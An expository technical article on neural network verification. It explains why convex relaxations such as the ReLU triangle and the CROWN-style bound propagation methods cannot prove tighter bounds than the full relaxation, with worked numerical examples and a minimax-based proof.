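# The convex relaxation barrier in neural network verification

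## What a verifier has to prove, and why it relaxes the problem

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove mathematically that a trained network behaves as required on every input in a specified set. Testing covers only the inputs someone chose to try. Verification is in demand partly because of adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered so that a classifier gets them wrong, even though they look unchanged to a person. It is also in demand for networks used in control systems. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) examined a family of 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. They proved, for example, that the system always reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

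Exact proofs of this kind take a lot of computation, so most fast verifiers solve an easier, convex problem whose answer errs in a known direction. The convex relaxation barrier is a limit on what a large family of these methods can prove, however well anyone tunes them. The name comes from *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019).

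### The verification problem

A feed-forward network passes numbers through a sequence of layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function. The most common choice in verification work is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, y), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A hidden ReLU layer with weight matrix W and bias vector b turns its input x into max(0, Wx + b), entry by entry. The last layer usually has no activation function.

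Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes, gives an example small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, three hidden ReLU neurons and one output:

f(x₁, x₂) = max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂) − max(0, −x₂)

The last two terms always add up to x₂, so the network computes the larger of its two inputs. Bollig then keeps the connections and changes the weights and biases. The new network maps (3, 2) to 3.049 and (4, 93) to 92.79, and it is much less clear what function it computes. The same is true of trained networks, which are far larger.

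A classifier outputs a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. The margin is the score of the true class minus the score of a rival. With ten classes there are nine margins, and the classifier is right about an input when all nine are positive. Each margin is a weighted sum, like the scores themselves, so a verifier can build it into the last layer and treat it as the network's only output.

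The set of allowed inputs is usually a box around one input x₀, such as a photograph. Each coordinate can move up or down by at most a radius ε, independently of the others. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, ε = 8/255 allows every pixel to become up to eight steps brighter or darker. The benchmarks of the field's annual competition, described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), include radii of 1/255, 2/255 and 8/255.

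The verification problem is then a minimisation:

minimise the margin f(x) over all x in the box of radius ε around x₀

If the minimum is positive for every rival class, no allowed change to the input can alter the classification, so the network is robust at x₀. If the minimum is zero or negative for some rival, that rival ties or wins on at least one allowed input.

### Upper bounds, lower bounds and soundness

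An adversarial attack searches for the minimum margin, typically by following the margin's gradient downhill from a starting point inside the box. The true minimum cannot be higher than the margin of any input the attack tries, so the attack gives an upper bound on the minimum. If that bound is zero or below, the attack has found a counterexample. If the lowest margin it finds is 0.3, the true minimum might be 0.29 or it might be −2. A proof of robustness needs a positive lower bound on the minimum.

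An attack can fail even when a counterexample exists. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 networks with 206 planted counterexamples, keeping only those that a strong attack had missed. They then ran existing verifiers on these cases, where any claim of robustness had to be wrong. The test exposed bugs in three well-established tools, including α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition.

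Those bugs were failures of soundness. A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if, given enough time, it settles every case exactly. Soundness matters more, and the competition's scoring reflects this. Ladner and colleagues report that a correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and "unknown" or a timeout scores 0. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) uses a weaker definition of completeness, which requires only that a verifier confirm every true property. An attack that reports "robust" whenever it finds no counterexample is complete in this sense but unsound.

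Szász and colleagues also raise a separate problem. Proofs about networks normally assume exact real arithmetic, but deployed networks round. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes to 1 in double precision but 0 in single precision. They built networks whose behaviour depended on details like this, and could fool every verifier they tested. The barrier concerns networks computed in exact arithmetic, so more careful rounding would not remove it.

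### Why exact verification is hard

Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether some allowed input produces a forbidden output is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired flaws in that proof and showed that the problem stays NP-hard with a single hidden layer. According to *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026), even a ReLU network with layers four neurons wide and a single input between 0 and 1 is hard to certify.

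The bend in the ReLU makes the minimisation hard. Each neuron is either active, passing its input through, or inactive, giving zero. Fixing every neuron's state makes the whole network linear and the minimisation easy. But n neurons have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states, and each of the collision-avoidance networks had 300 ReLUs.

Modern complete verifiers rule out most combinations without checking them individually, by splitting the problem into cases and bounding each one, but they can still run out of time. One benchmark in the 2026 competition came from a trial of α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness questions about six image classifiers trained for provable robustness, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per question. Ladner and colleagues report that the verifier timed out on 2,994 questions, about 5%, and on 14.33% of those for one classifier.

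### Minimising over a larger set

Fast verifiers therefore give up completeness and keep soundness. They do it by relaxation, which needs a few ideas from optimisation.

A set is convex if the straight segment between any two of its points stays inside it. A filled square is convex, but an L-shape is not, because the segment between the tips of the L passes outside the shape. The convex hull of a set is the smallest convex set that contains it. For example, the convex hull of three points not on one line is the filled triangle with those points as corners.

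A linear program minimises a linear function subject to linear equations and inequalities. For example, the minimum of x + y subject to x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0 and x + 2y ≥ 2 is 1, at x = 0 and y = 1. The points that satisfy the constraints always form a convex set, and every local minimum is also a global minimum. Known algorithms solve linear programs in polynomial time.

A relaxation replaces a problem's constraints with weaker ones, so more points satisfy them. For example, the smallest whole number n with 2n ≥ 3 is 2. If n doesn't have to be whole, the minimum falls to 1.5.

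It could not have risen. Suppose a set S lies inside a larger set T. The point where a function takes its minimum over S also belongs to T, so the minimum over T is at most as large:

minimum over T ≤ minimum over S

Let S be the set of values the network can produce on the input box, and let T be a convex set that contains S. The minimum margin over T is a lower bound on the true minimum, so if it is positive, the network is robust. This makes relaxed verifiers sound even when nobody knows how much larger T is than S.

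A negative relaxed minimum does not prove that the network is unsafe. The point that attains it may lie in T but outside S, as a combination of neuron values that no input produces. Either the network is unsafe or the relaxation is too loose, and the bound alone is not enough to determine which. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, used a relaxation of this sort to build a detector that flags every adversarial example within the chosen radius but can also flag harmless inputs. The gap, which is the true minimum minus the relaxation's bound, determines how often a verifier has to answer "unknown" about a robust network.

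### The triangle relaxation

To construct T, the verifier can leave the network's weighted sums as they are because they are already linear. It only has to replace the ReLUs, which requires the range of inputs each one can receive.

The pre-activation interval [l, u] of a neuron gives proven lower and upper limits on its input over all allowed network inputs. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, obtains a first version of this interval by interval arithmetic, which carries the limits on the network inputs forward through the layers and takes the worst case for each term of each sum. If l is zero or more, the neuron passes its input through unchanged for every allowed network input. If u is zero or less, it always outputs zero. In both cases the neuron is stable, and a linear equation describes it exactly. A neuron whose interval contains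 both negative and positive values is unstable, and unstable neurons make the problem non-convex.

Write y for the number entering an unstable neuron and z for its output. The graph of z = max(0, y) over [l, u] is a bent line, and its convex hull is a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Three inequalities describe it:

z ≥ 0

z ≥ y

z ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l)

This is the triangle relaxation. For the interval [−1, 1] the third inequality becomes z ≤ (y + 1)/2, and the triangle treats the neuron as follows:

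| Number entering (y) | True output | Outputs the triangle allows |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0 to 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The relaxation is exact at both ends of the interval and least accurate at the bend, where the output can be too high by 0.5. On the narrower interval [−0.5, 0.5], the worst error is 0.25. Narrow intervals are therefore important, and the relaxation itself can provide them. Ehlers minimises and maximises each neuron's value over the relaxed network, uses the results to draw smaller triangles, and repeats the process if this is worthwhile.

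Replacing every unstable ReLU with a triangle, while keeping the weighted sums and the box, turns minimising the margin into a linear program, the full relaxation of the verification problem. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) describes this program as small and relatively easy to solve in practice. Wong and Kolter disagree, and consider it out of reach when a standard solver has to solve a separate program for every input and every rival class. This is one reason many verifiers instead use faster methods that bound each neuron with a single line above and a single line below.

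Bollig's small network, which outputs the larger of x₁ and x₂, shows how the full relaxation can fail. We treat this output as a margin and consider the box of radius 1 around the point (1.25, 0), where x₁ runs from 0.25 to 2.25 and x₂ from −1 to 1. The larger of the two is never below 0.25, so the true minimum margin is 0.25 and the network is robust on this box.

The three neurons receive x₁ − x₂, x₂ and −x₂. Their pre-activation intervals are [−0.75, 3.25], [−1, 1] and [−1, 1], so all three are unstable and each gets a triangle. The linear program reaches its minimum at x₁ = 0.25 and x₂ = 0, where the first neuron outputs 0.25 and the second outputs 0, as in the real network. The third neuron receives 0 and should output 0, but its triangle allows any output up to 0.5. Because this output is subtracted in the margin, the minimum sets it to 0.5. The relaxed margin is therefore 0.25 + 0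 − 0.5 = −0.25. The gap is 0.5, and the certificate fails even though the box contains no counterexample.

The relaxation loses precision because it handles the neurons one at a time. In the real network, the second output minus the third always equals x₂, but three separate triangles do not preserve that relation. The triangles cannot be tightened, because the intervals here are exact and each triangle is already the smallest convex set that contains its neuron's graph. When Salman and colleagues call a relaxation optimal, they mean optimal for a single activation step, not for the whole network.

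In a network with three hidden neurons, it is easy to trace how the relaxation loosens the bound. In a network with many layers, every triangle adds some slack, and slack in early layers widens the intervals in later layers, which makes their triangles larger. How tight can the final bound be if a verifier gives every neuron the best relaxation possible for that neuron alone?

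## Bounding a network with one line above and one below each neuron

Verifiers that keep only one line above and one line below each neuron compute a lower bound on the margin by multiplying matrices, without solving the linear program. Several research groups from different fields developed this approach between late 2017 and early 2019. They used different terminology, but their methods were closely related, and some were identical. α,β-CROWN is named after one of these methods, CROWN.

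### The two lines

Take an unstable neuron with pre-activation interval [l, u], input y and output z. The upper edge of its triangle is already a single straight line:

z ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l)

The lower boundary has two edges, z ≥ 0 and z ≥ y, and no single line can follow both. But every line through the origin with a slope α between 0 and 1 stays below the ReLU:

z ≥ αy

The lower bound holds for positive y because αy is at most y, and for negative y because αy is at most 0. These two lines are the neuron's bounding lines, and α is their only free parameter. A stable neuron is already linear, so it doesn't require choosing α.

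A single lower line always allows some outputs that the triangle excludes. On the interval [−1, 1], the line with α = 0 is exact at y = −1, but at y = 1 it allows an output of 0 where the triangle allows only 1. With α = 0.5, the line lies 0.5 below the ReLU at both ends. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, accepted this looser bound in their verifier DeepPoly because two lower lines per neuron could make the number of constraints grow very quickly. If ten neurons in a layer each had two lower lines, a verifier could have 1,024 combinations to carry back to the previous layer.

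### From the output back to the input

Bound propagation starts at the margin, which is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs plus a constant. To bound the margin from below, the verifier replaces each output that has a positive weight with its lower line, because a lower output reduces the margin. If the weight is negative, a higher output reduces the margin, so the verifier uses the upper line.

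To write down one step, suppose the verifier has already shown that

f(x) ≥ Σⱼ aⱼzⱼ + c

where the zⱼ are the outputs of some hidden layer. At the start this is an equality, with the output weights as the aⱼ and the output bias as c. The verifier now puts in the lines of the unstable neurons:

aⱼzⱼ ≥ aⱼαⱼyⱼ if aⱼ ≥ 0

aⱼzⱼ ≥ aⱼuⱼ(yⱼ − lⱼ)/(uⱼ − lⱼ) if aⱼ < 0

The second line works because multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it. Let dⱼ be the slope of whichever line the verifier used for neuron j (1 or 0 if the neuron is stable). Each yⱼ is itself a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, with weights Wⱼᵢ and bias bⱼ. Substituting that sum gives a bound of the same form, one layer closer to the input, with new coefficients and a new constant:

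a′ᵢ = Σⱼ aⱼdⱼWⱼᵢ

c′ = c + Σⱼ aⱼdⱼbⱼ − Σ aⱼuⱼlⱼ/(uⱼ − lⱼ)

The last sum runs only over the unstable neurons with negative aⱼ, and it always lowers the constant. At the next layer, the verifier has to choose lines by the signs of the new coefficients a′ᵢ, which can differ from the signs of the weights in that layer.

After the last substitution only the inputs remain:

f(x) ≥ Σᵢ aᵢxᵢ + c for every x in the box

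A single linear function now lies below the whole network on the whole box. Minimising it takes no search, because the inputs move independently. Each one goes to whichever end of its range makes its term smallest, which lowers the sum by ε|aᵢ| compared with the centre x₀. The bound is therefore

Σᵢ aᵢx₀ᵢ + c − ε Σᵢ |aᵢ|

and if it is positive, the network is robust at x₀. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, proved this formula for any activation function that has a line above and a line below. They also covered allowed sets of other shapes. For a Euclidean ball of radius ε, for example, the length of the coefficient vector takes the place of the sum of absolute values.

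The DeepPoly paper has an example with two hidden layers and two inputs, each between −1 and 1:

z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

z₃ = ReLU(z₁ + z₂), z₄ = ReLU(z₁ − z₂)

output = z₃ + z₄ + 1

We look for an upper bound on the output, which takes the same procedure with the two lines exchanged. The third neuron is stable because its input is never negative, so z₃ = z₁ + z₂. The fourth receives values in [−2, 2], which gives the upper line z₄ ≤ 0.5(z₁ − z₂) + 1. Substituting both, the output is at most

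1.5z₁ + 0.5z₂ + 2

Both coefficients are positive, so the first layer also uses its upper lines, 0.5(x₁ + x₂) + 1 and 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 1. The output is then at most x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 4, which cannot exceed 5.5 on the box. The true maximum is 5, at x₁ = x₂ = 1. The bound is this close partly because z₂ raises the third neuron's input and lowers the fourth's, and the substitution merges these two effects into one coefficient before it bounds anything.

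### Intervals for the hidden neurons, and the cost

The lines depend on l and u, so the verifier needs a pre-activation interval for every hidden neuron before it can bound the margin. Bound propagation can also compute these intervals. The pre-activations in the first hidden layer are linear functions of x, so the closed form gives their exact ranges. For a neuron in a deeper layer, the verifier treats its pre-activation as the network's output and runs the same backward substitution from there, once for the lower limit and once for the upper. It has to finish each layer before starting the next.

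The backward passes therefore get longer as the verifier moves through the network. The pass for layer k crosses k layers, so m layers take 1 + 2 + … + m = m(m + 1)/2 layer crossings, which grows with the square of the depth. With n neurons per layer, each crossing takes about n³ operations, because bounding a whole layer at once means multiplying n × n matrices. Zhang and colleagues put the total at O(m²n³).

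This takes polynomial time and, in practice, is much faster than linear programming. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, compared the two on classifiers of handwritten digits from MNIST. They used binary search to find the certified radius, the largest ε for which a method can prove robustness. On a two-layer network with 1,024 neurons per layer, their method Fast-Lin certified an average radius of 0.0308 in 0.16 seconds per image. A linear-programming baseline reached 0.0339, 10% more, but took 20.8 seconds. Fast-Lin could also handle networks with more than 10,000 neurons in tens of seconds on one processor core, while linear programming became impractical beyond about 4,000 neurons.

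### How the founding methods set the slope

The founding methods all use the triangle's upper edge as the upper line of an unstable neuron. They differ in the lower slope.

Wong and Kolter came to the procedure through duality. Every linear program that minimises something has a companion program, its dual, that maximises something else, and any point satisfying the dual's constraints gives a lower bound on the original minimum. They wrote down the dual of the full relaxation and found that it had the form of a network run backwards, nearly identical to the one that computes gradients in training. At each unstable neuron, the signal passing backwards is multiplied by u/(u − l) if it has one sign and by a free number between 0 and 1 if it has the other. The free number is the slope α. Since any value gives a valid bound, Wong and Kolter did not search for the best one and set

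α = u/(u − l)

This is also the slope of the upper line, so the two bounding lines are parallel.

Fast-Lin uses the same parallel lines, which Weng and colleagues chose for efficiency. Because the lines are parallel, the lower and upper bounds on a neuron have the same coefficients and differ only in their constants, so one chain of matrix products is enough to compute both. Weng and colleagues did not use duality, and noted that the two approaches "coincidentally" led to the same procedure for the layer bounds.

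A third approach came from abstract interpretation, which analyses computer programs by running them on whole sets of values at once. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018), in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, used it to build DeepZ, whose guarantees hold despite rounding errors in the verifier's calculations. According to Salman and colleagues, DeepZ relaxes ReLUs with the same parallel lines as Fast-Lin and gives numerically identical bounds.

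CROWN, the method of Zhang and colleagues, dropped the requirement that the lines be parallel. It sets the slope separately for each neuron so as to minimise the area between the lower line and the ReLU. Over the interval [l, u] that area is

αl²/2 + (1 − α)u²/2

The first term is the error on the negative side and the second is the error on the positive side. The expression is linear in α, so it is always minimised at α = 0 or α = 1. CROWN takes α = 1 (the bound z ≥ y) if the interval is mostly positive, meaning u ≥ |l|, and α = 0 (the bound z ≥ 0) otherwise.

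Zhang and colleagues tested the change on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, using a seven-layer network with 1,024 neurons per layer. The average certified radius rose 26%, from 0.00134 with Fast-Lin to 0.00169 with CROWN, while the time per image rose from 9 to 17 seconds. CROWN's formulas reduce to Fast-Lin when both slopes are set to u/(u − l).

CROWN also extended the method beyond ReLUs to S-shaped activation functions such as the sigmoid and tanh, without changing the backward substitution. These functions curve upwards for negative inputs and downwards for positive ones. On an interval with only positive inputs, the chord between the curve's end points lies below the curve and any tangent lies above it. On an interval with only negative inputs, the chord lies above the curve and any tangent lies below it. If the interval contains both negative and positive inputs, CROWN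 draws each line through one end point so that it touches the curve on the other side of zero, and finds the point of contact by binary search.

DeepPoly follows the same least-area rule as CROWN, and Salman and colleagues report that the two give numerically identical bounds. The exception is when u = |l|, because every slope α then gives the same area and the rule doesn't determine which to use. CROWN takes α = 1 and DeepPoly takes α = 0, and the resulting bounds can differ a lot, as an example below shows. The area rule is only a heuristic, since it is based on one neuron's graph and doesn't account for what the rest of the network does with that neuron's output.

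### Interval propagation

Interval propagation is the simplest method. It uses interval arithmetic, which Ehlers used to compute a first set of limits, all the way to the output. *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* (Tang, 2022) describes it and the methods above as part of one scheme.

Interval propagation amounts to putting one horizontal line above and one below every neuron, including stable ones. These lines give the range of each output but not which inputs produce its extremes. In the DeepPoly example, z₁ and z₂ each lie between 0 and 2, so interval propagation allows z₁ + z₂ to reach 4 and z₁ − z₂ to reach 2, and bounds the output by 4 + 2 + 1 = 7. But z₁ and z₂ cannot both be 2, because z₁ reaches 2 only when x₂ = 1 and z₂ only when x₂ = −1. Backward substitution to the inputs retains some of this dependence, which lowers the bound to 5.5.

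Interval propagation needs only one forward pass, and its computation grows in proportion to the depth instead of the depth squared. Tang's scheme has a setting for how many layers the verifier substitutes backwards from each layer. Zero gives interval propagation, and full depth gives Fast-Lin or CROWN, depending on the lines used. CROWN-IBP lies in between, using interval propagation for the hidden neurons and one full backward pass for the output.

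Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) acknowledged in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* that interval bounds can be quite weak for general networks. They were still able to use interval bounds by training networks on which the bounds are tight.

Bound propagation with a lower slope of 0 at every unstable neuron is never looser than interval propagation, because its lines always lie on or inside the horizontal ones. In this sense, interval propagation is the coarsest of these methods. With other slopes, bound propagation can be looser. For a single ReLU on [−1, 1], interval propagation finds the correct minimum of 0, while the lower line with α = 1 falls to −1. Tang's scheme therefore computes each neuron's interval with both methods and keeps the tighter limit on each side.

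### What a solver can add once the lines are fixed

Bound propagation picks the worst line for each neuron and never reconsiders, so one might expect a linear-programming solver to get more out of the same lines. Lyu, Ko and colleagues (2019), in *Fastened CROWN*, proved that it cannot, under three conditions:

- each neuron has exactly one upper and one lower bounding line
- the linear program uses the same lines as CROWN
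- every bound in the calculation, including the intervals of the hidden neurons, uses the same pair of lines for a given neuron

Lyu and colleagues call the last condition self-consistency. When all three hold, CROWN's closed form is the exact optimum of the linear program.

We can run the input that minimizes CROWN's final linear function forward through the relaxed network, giving each neuron the output on the line that the backward pass chose for it. Self-consistency keeps every neuron's input inside its interval, where the lower line is below the upper one, so this assignment satisfies all the program's constraints. It also turns every inequality in the backward pass into an equality, so the relaxed margin equals CROWN's bound. The program's minimum therefore equals CROWN's bound, since it can't be higher than this margin, and it can't be lower because the backward pass used only constraints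 that are in the program.

This argument can fail if the intervals come from another method. A tighter interval might exclude the assignment just described, and a solver could then use that interval to find a better bound. When Lyu and colleagues broke self-consistency, CROWN and the linear program gave different results, even with the same lines.

They also proved that under self-consistency, replacing a line with a tighter one never worsens the bound. One lower line is tighter than another if it stays below the activation function and lies above the other line everywhere inside the interval. For an unstable ReLU, the theorem does not help choose between two lower lines through the origin with different slopes, because they cross there and neither is tighter than the other.

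The linear program in the theorem is looser than the full relaxation, which keeps both lower edges of every triangle. With only one lower line per neuron, running a solver doesn't improve the bounds, and they can be tightened only by choosing different lines.

### A running example

How much the slope matters is visible in a network with two inputs and one hidden layer of four neurons:

h(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + 1) − ReLU(x₁) + 1.25

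Both inputs range from −1 to 1, and we treat h as a margin. Its true minimum is 0.25. To see this, note that ReLU(p) + ReLU(q) is never less than ReLU(p + q), so the first two terms add up to at least ReLU(2x₁), which is 2ReLU(x₁). The third neuron's input is never negative, so its output is x₁ + 1. Together,

h ≥ 2ReLU(x₁) − (x₁ + 1) − ReLU(x₁) + 1.25 = ReLU(x₁) − x₁ + 0.25

and the right-hand side is at least 0.25, since ReLU(x₁) ≥ x₁. At x₁ = x₂ = 0, h equals 0.25 exactly. The network is therefore robust on this box, and a verifier should be able to certify it.

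The first two neurons receive values in [−2, 2] and the last one receives values in [−1, 1], so these three are unstable. The third neuron receives values in [0, 2], so it is stable. These intervals are exact.

Bound propagation replaces the last neuron, which has a negative weight, with its upper line 0.5(x₁ + 1). The first two neurons have positive weights and get lower lines with a slope to choose. If both have the same slope α, their lines α(x₁ + x₂) and α(x₁ − x₂) add up to 2αx₁, and x₂ drops out. With α = 0.5, for example, the bound is

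h ≥ x₁ − (x₁ + 1) − 0.5(x₁ + 1) + 1.25 = −0.5x₁ − 0.25

which falls to −0.75 at x₁ = 1. The founding methods use three different slopes here:

| Lower slope α | Linear function below h | Its minimum on the box | Methods that choose this slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.5x₁ − 0.25 | −1.75, at x₁ = 1 | DeepPoly |
| 0.5 | −0.5x₁ − 0.25 | −0.75, at x₁ = 1 | Wong and Kolter, Fast-Lin, DeepZ |
| 1 | 0.5x₁ − 0.25 | −0.75, at x₁ = −1 | CROWN |

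The intervals of the first two neurons are both symmetric around zero. This is the tie that DeepPoly and CROWN break differently, and their bounds differ by 1.0. Interval propagation gives 0 + 0 − 2 − 1 + 1.25 = −1.75, the same as DeepPoly.

None of these methods certifies h, and by the theorem of Lyu and colleagues, a solver using the same lines would do no better. But the table covers only three of the possible slopes, and the two neurons don't need to share one, so these results don't rule out that a better choice of slopes would certify h.

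## Why the best linear bound equals the value of the full relaxation

No choice of slopes certifies h. The best one gives the first two neurons a slope of 0.75 each and proves h ≥ −0.25, while the true minimum is 0.25. The full relaxation, which keeps all three edges of every triangle and can be solved by linear programming, also gives −0.25. For any ReLU network, the best choice of slopes gives the same value as the full relaxation, under a condition on the pre-activation intervals. The proof must show that no lines give a tighter bound than the full relaxation and that some lines match it.

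### The full relaxation for other activation functions

So far the full relaxation has meant one triangle per unstable ReLU. Salman and colleagues define it for other activation functions as well. A function is convex if the straight segment between two points of its graph never runs below the graph, and concave if the segment never runs above it. For an activation function σ on the interval [l, u], let low(y) be the greatest convex function that never exceeds σ there, and let up(y) be the smallest concave function that never falls below σ. The inequalities

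low(y) ≤ z ≤ up(y), with l ≤ y ≤ u

then describe the convex hull of the neuron's graph. The full relaxation imposes them on every neuron and otherwise works as before.

For an unstable ReLU, low(y) is max(0, y) and up(y) is the triangle's upper edge, so the relaxation is again the triangle. A step function, which jumps from 0 to 1, needs four linear constraints. The boundary of tanh's hull typically follows the curve for part of the interval and a straight line for the rest, so the full relaxation of a network with tanh neurons is convex but not a linear program. For max pooling, which outputs the largest of several inputs, Salman and colleagues point out that Ehlers's older linear constraints are looser than the hull.

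### Why no lines can do better

Any line that stays below σ on [l, u] also stays below low(y), because a line is convex and low(y) is the greatest convex function below σ. Similarly, any line above σ stays above up(y). Every combination of neuron values that satisfies the full relaxation therefore also satisfies the linear bounds, whichever lines the verifier picks.

Bound propagation derives its bound from the line inequalities and the weighted sums alone. The bound must then hold wherever those inequalities hold, including at the point where the full relaxation attains its minimum. Hence, for the same pre-activation intervals,

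bound from any choice of lines ≤ value of the full relaxation

The same argument proves the inequality even if a verifier uses five lower lines per neuron instead of one, curved convex bounds, or different lines on every backward pass.

### Why some lines do equally well

Start with one hidden layer of ReLUs, where the margin is Σⱼ aⱼzⱼ + c. Once we fix the input x, every yⱼ is fixed. As in bound propagation, the margin is smallest when neurons with aⱼ ≥ 0 output as little as possible, here max(0, yⱼ), and the others lie on the upper edge of their triangles. The only bends left are the terms max(0, yⱼ). Each of these is the largest of the neuron's possible lower lines:

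max(0, y) = the maximum of αy over all α between 0 and 1

The maximum is at α = 1 if y is positive and at α = 0 if y is negative. Write L(x, α) for the linear function of x that bound propagation produces with slopes α. The full relaxation then has the value

min over x of ( max over α of L(x, α) )

Bound propagation with the best slopes gives the same expression in the opposite order:

max over α of ( min over x of L(x, α) )

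The two expressions have equal values by von Neumann's minimax theorem. In general, the second could be lower, because it uses one set of slopes for the whole box, while in the first the slopes can change with the input. The theorem states that the order of minimization and maximization makes no difference if x and α each range over a closed, bounded convex set and L is linear in either one when the other is held fixed. Here x ranges over a box and each slope over the interval from 0 to 1. L is linear in x by construction and in the slopes because each slope appears only in its own neuron's term.

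For h, with slopes α₁ and α₂ on the first two neurons,

L(x, α) = (α₁ + α₂ − 1.5)x₁ + (α₁ − α₂)x₂ − 0.25

and its minimum on the box is

−0.25 − |α₁ + α₂ − 1.5| − |α₁ − α₂|

This reproduces the founding methods' bounds. The bound is highest when both absolute values are zero, which happens only at α₁ = α₂ = 0.75. L then no longer depends on either input, so it equals −0.25 everywhere on the box.

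The full relaxation cannot have a lower value than −0.25, since these lines prove that bound. It also reaches −0.25, at x₁ = x₂ = 0. In the real network the four neurons then output 0, 0, 1 and 0, and h is 0.25. The last neuron's triangle, however, allows an output of 0.5 for an input of 0. With that output,

0 + 0 − 1 − 0.5 + 1.25 = −0.25

No input produces this combination of values, but each neuron's input and output values lie inside that neuron's convex hull. The entire gap of 0.5 comes from the last neuron, whose upper line has a fixed slope.

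A deeper network requires the same exchange once per layer, starting from the last hidden layer. The role of x is now played by the outputs of the layer before, which range over the convex set of values that the relaxed earlier layers allow. After the exchange, the last layer's slopes are on the outside, and what remains inside is a linear function of the previous layer's outputs to minimise. That is the full relaxation of a network with one layer fewer, and its coefficients are the a′ᵢ of the backward pass. Repeating the step until only the inputs are left gives

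value of the full relaxation = max over all slopes of ( min over x in the box of L(x, α) )

L is no longer jointly linear in all the slopes, because slopes from different layers multiply each other. The proof does not require joint linearity, because each exchange involves only one layer's slopes.

The argument requires every value y that the relaxed earlier layers can send to a neuron to lie inside that neuron's interval [l, u]. Otherwise, the neuron can't always be given the output max(0, y). The condition holds when the verifier computes the intervals by bound propagation or by the full relaxation, because limits proved in these ways apply to the relaxed network as well as the real one. Intervals from other sources can violate it, as a later example shows.

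The proof carries over to other activation functions with a small change. For each slope s, let t(s) be the highest intercept for which the line sy + t(s) stays below σ on the interval. Then low(y) is the maximum of sy + t(s) over all slopes. The intercept t(s) is concave in s rather than linear, but versions of the minimax theorem cover this case. Upper lines work the same way with the signs reversed, so for a function like tanh the verifier chooses a slope for both the lower and the upper line.

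### Slopes as multipliers

Linear programming duality gives the same equality for ReLU networks and also explains what a slope is. Wong and Kolter attached a multiplier to each constraint, a nonnegative number by which they multiplied the inequality before adding it to the others.

Consider a neuron whose output has a coefficient a > 0. Let p be the multiplier of z ≥ 0 and q the multiplier of z ≥ y, with p + q = a. Adding the two multiplied inequalities gives

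az = pz + qz ≥ qy

Dividing by a turns this into z ≥ αy with

α = q/(p + q)

The slope is thus the share of the neuron's coefficient that goes to the edge z ≥ y. For h, each of the first two neurons has a coefficient of 1, and the best multipliers are p = 0.25 and q = 0.75. The founding methods chose these shares by a fixed rule, whereas a linear-programming solver finds the best ones as a by-product of solving the full relaxation.

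The same averaging works for other functions with several lower bounds. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) applies it to the product of two variables, which has two lower bounding planes on a box. Any weighted average of the two planes is also a valid lower bound.

By strong duality, a linear program and its dual have the same optimal value whenever the program has a finite optimum. The best multipliers therefore give a bound equal to the value of the full relaxation. Lyu and colleagues showed that a solver cannot improve the bound once a verifier has fixed one lower line per neuron. Duality shows that if those lines have the best slopes, the bound also matches that of a solver that keeps both lower edges.

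### Two other routes to the same value

For tanh and the sigmoid, the full relaxation has curved constraints, so linear programming duality does not apply. In a convex program with such constraints, the best dual bound can be lower than the true optimum. The usual way to rule this out is Slater's condition, which requires a feasible point that satisfies every curved inequality strictly.

Salman and colleagues found that this condition fails in ordinary networks. Suppose a neuron has weight 0 and bias −1, so its input is always −1, and the verifier uses the loose interval [−1, 1]. At y = −1 the triangle is a single point, so there is no room between its lower and upper boundary. This is harmless for a ReLU because its constraints are linear. A tanh neuron with the same input and interval would also leave no room, but its constraints are not linear, so Slater's condition would not help.

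Their Theorem 4.1 proves strong duality without it. The theorem assumes only that the lower and upper bounding functions have a finite Lipschitz constant on the interval, which limits how steep they can be. The square root on the interval from 0 to 1 would fail because it becomes infinitely steep at 0. The proof relaxes every constraint by a small amount and shows that the minimum falls by at most a constant times that amount. A convex problem with this property has the same optimal value as its dual. The theorem holds for both loose and tight intervals and for any convex and concave bounding functions, even those looser than the hull.

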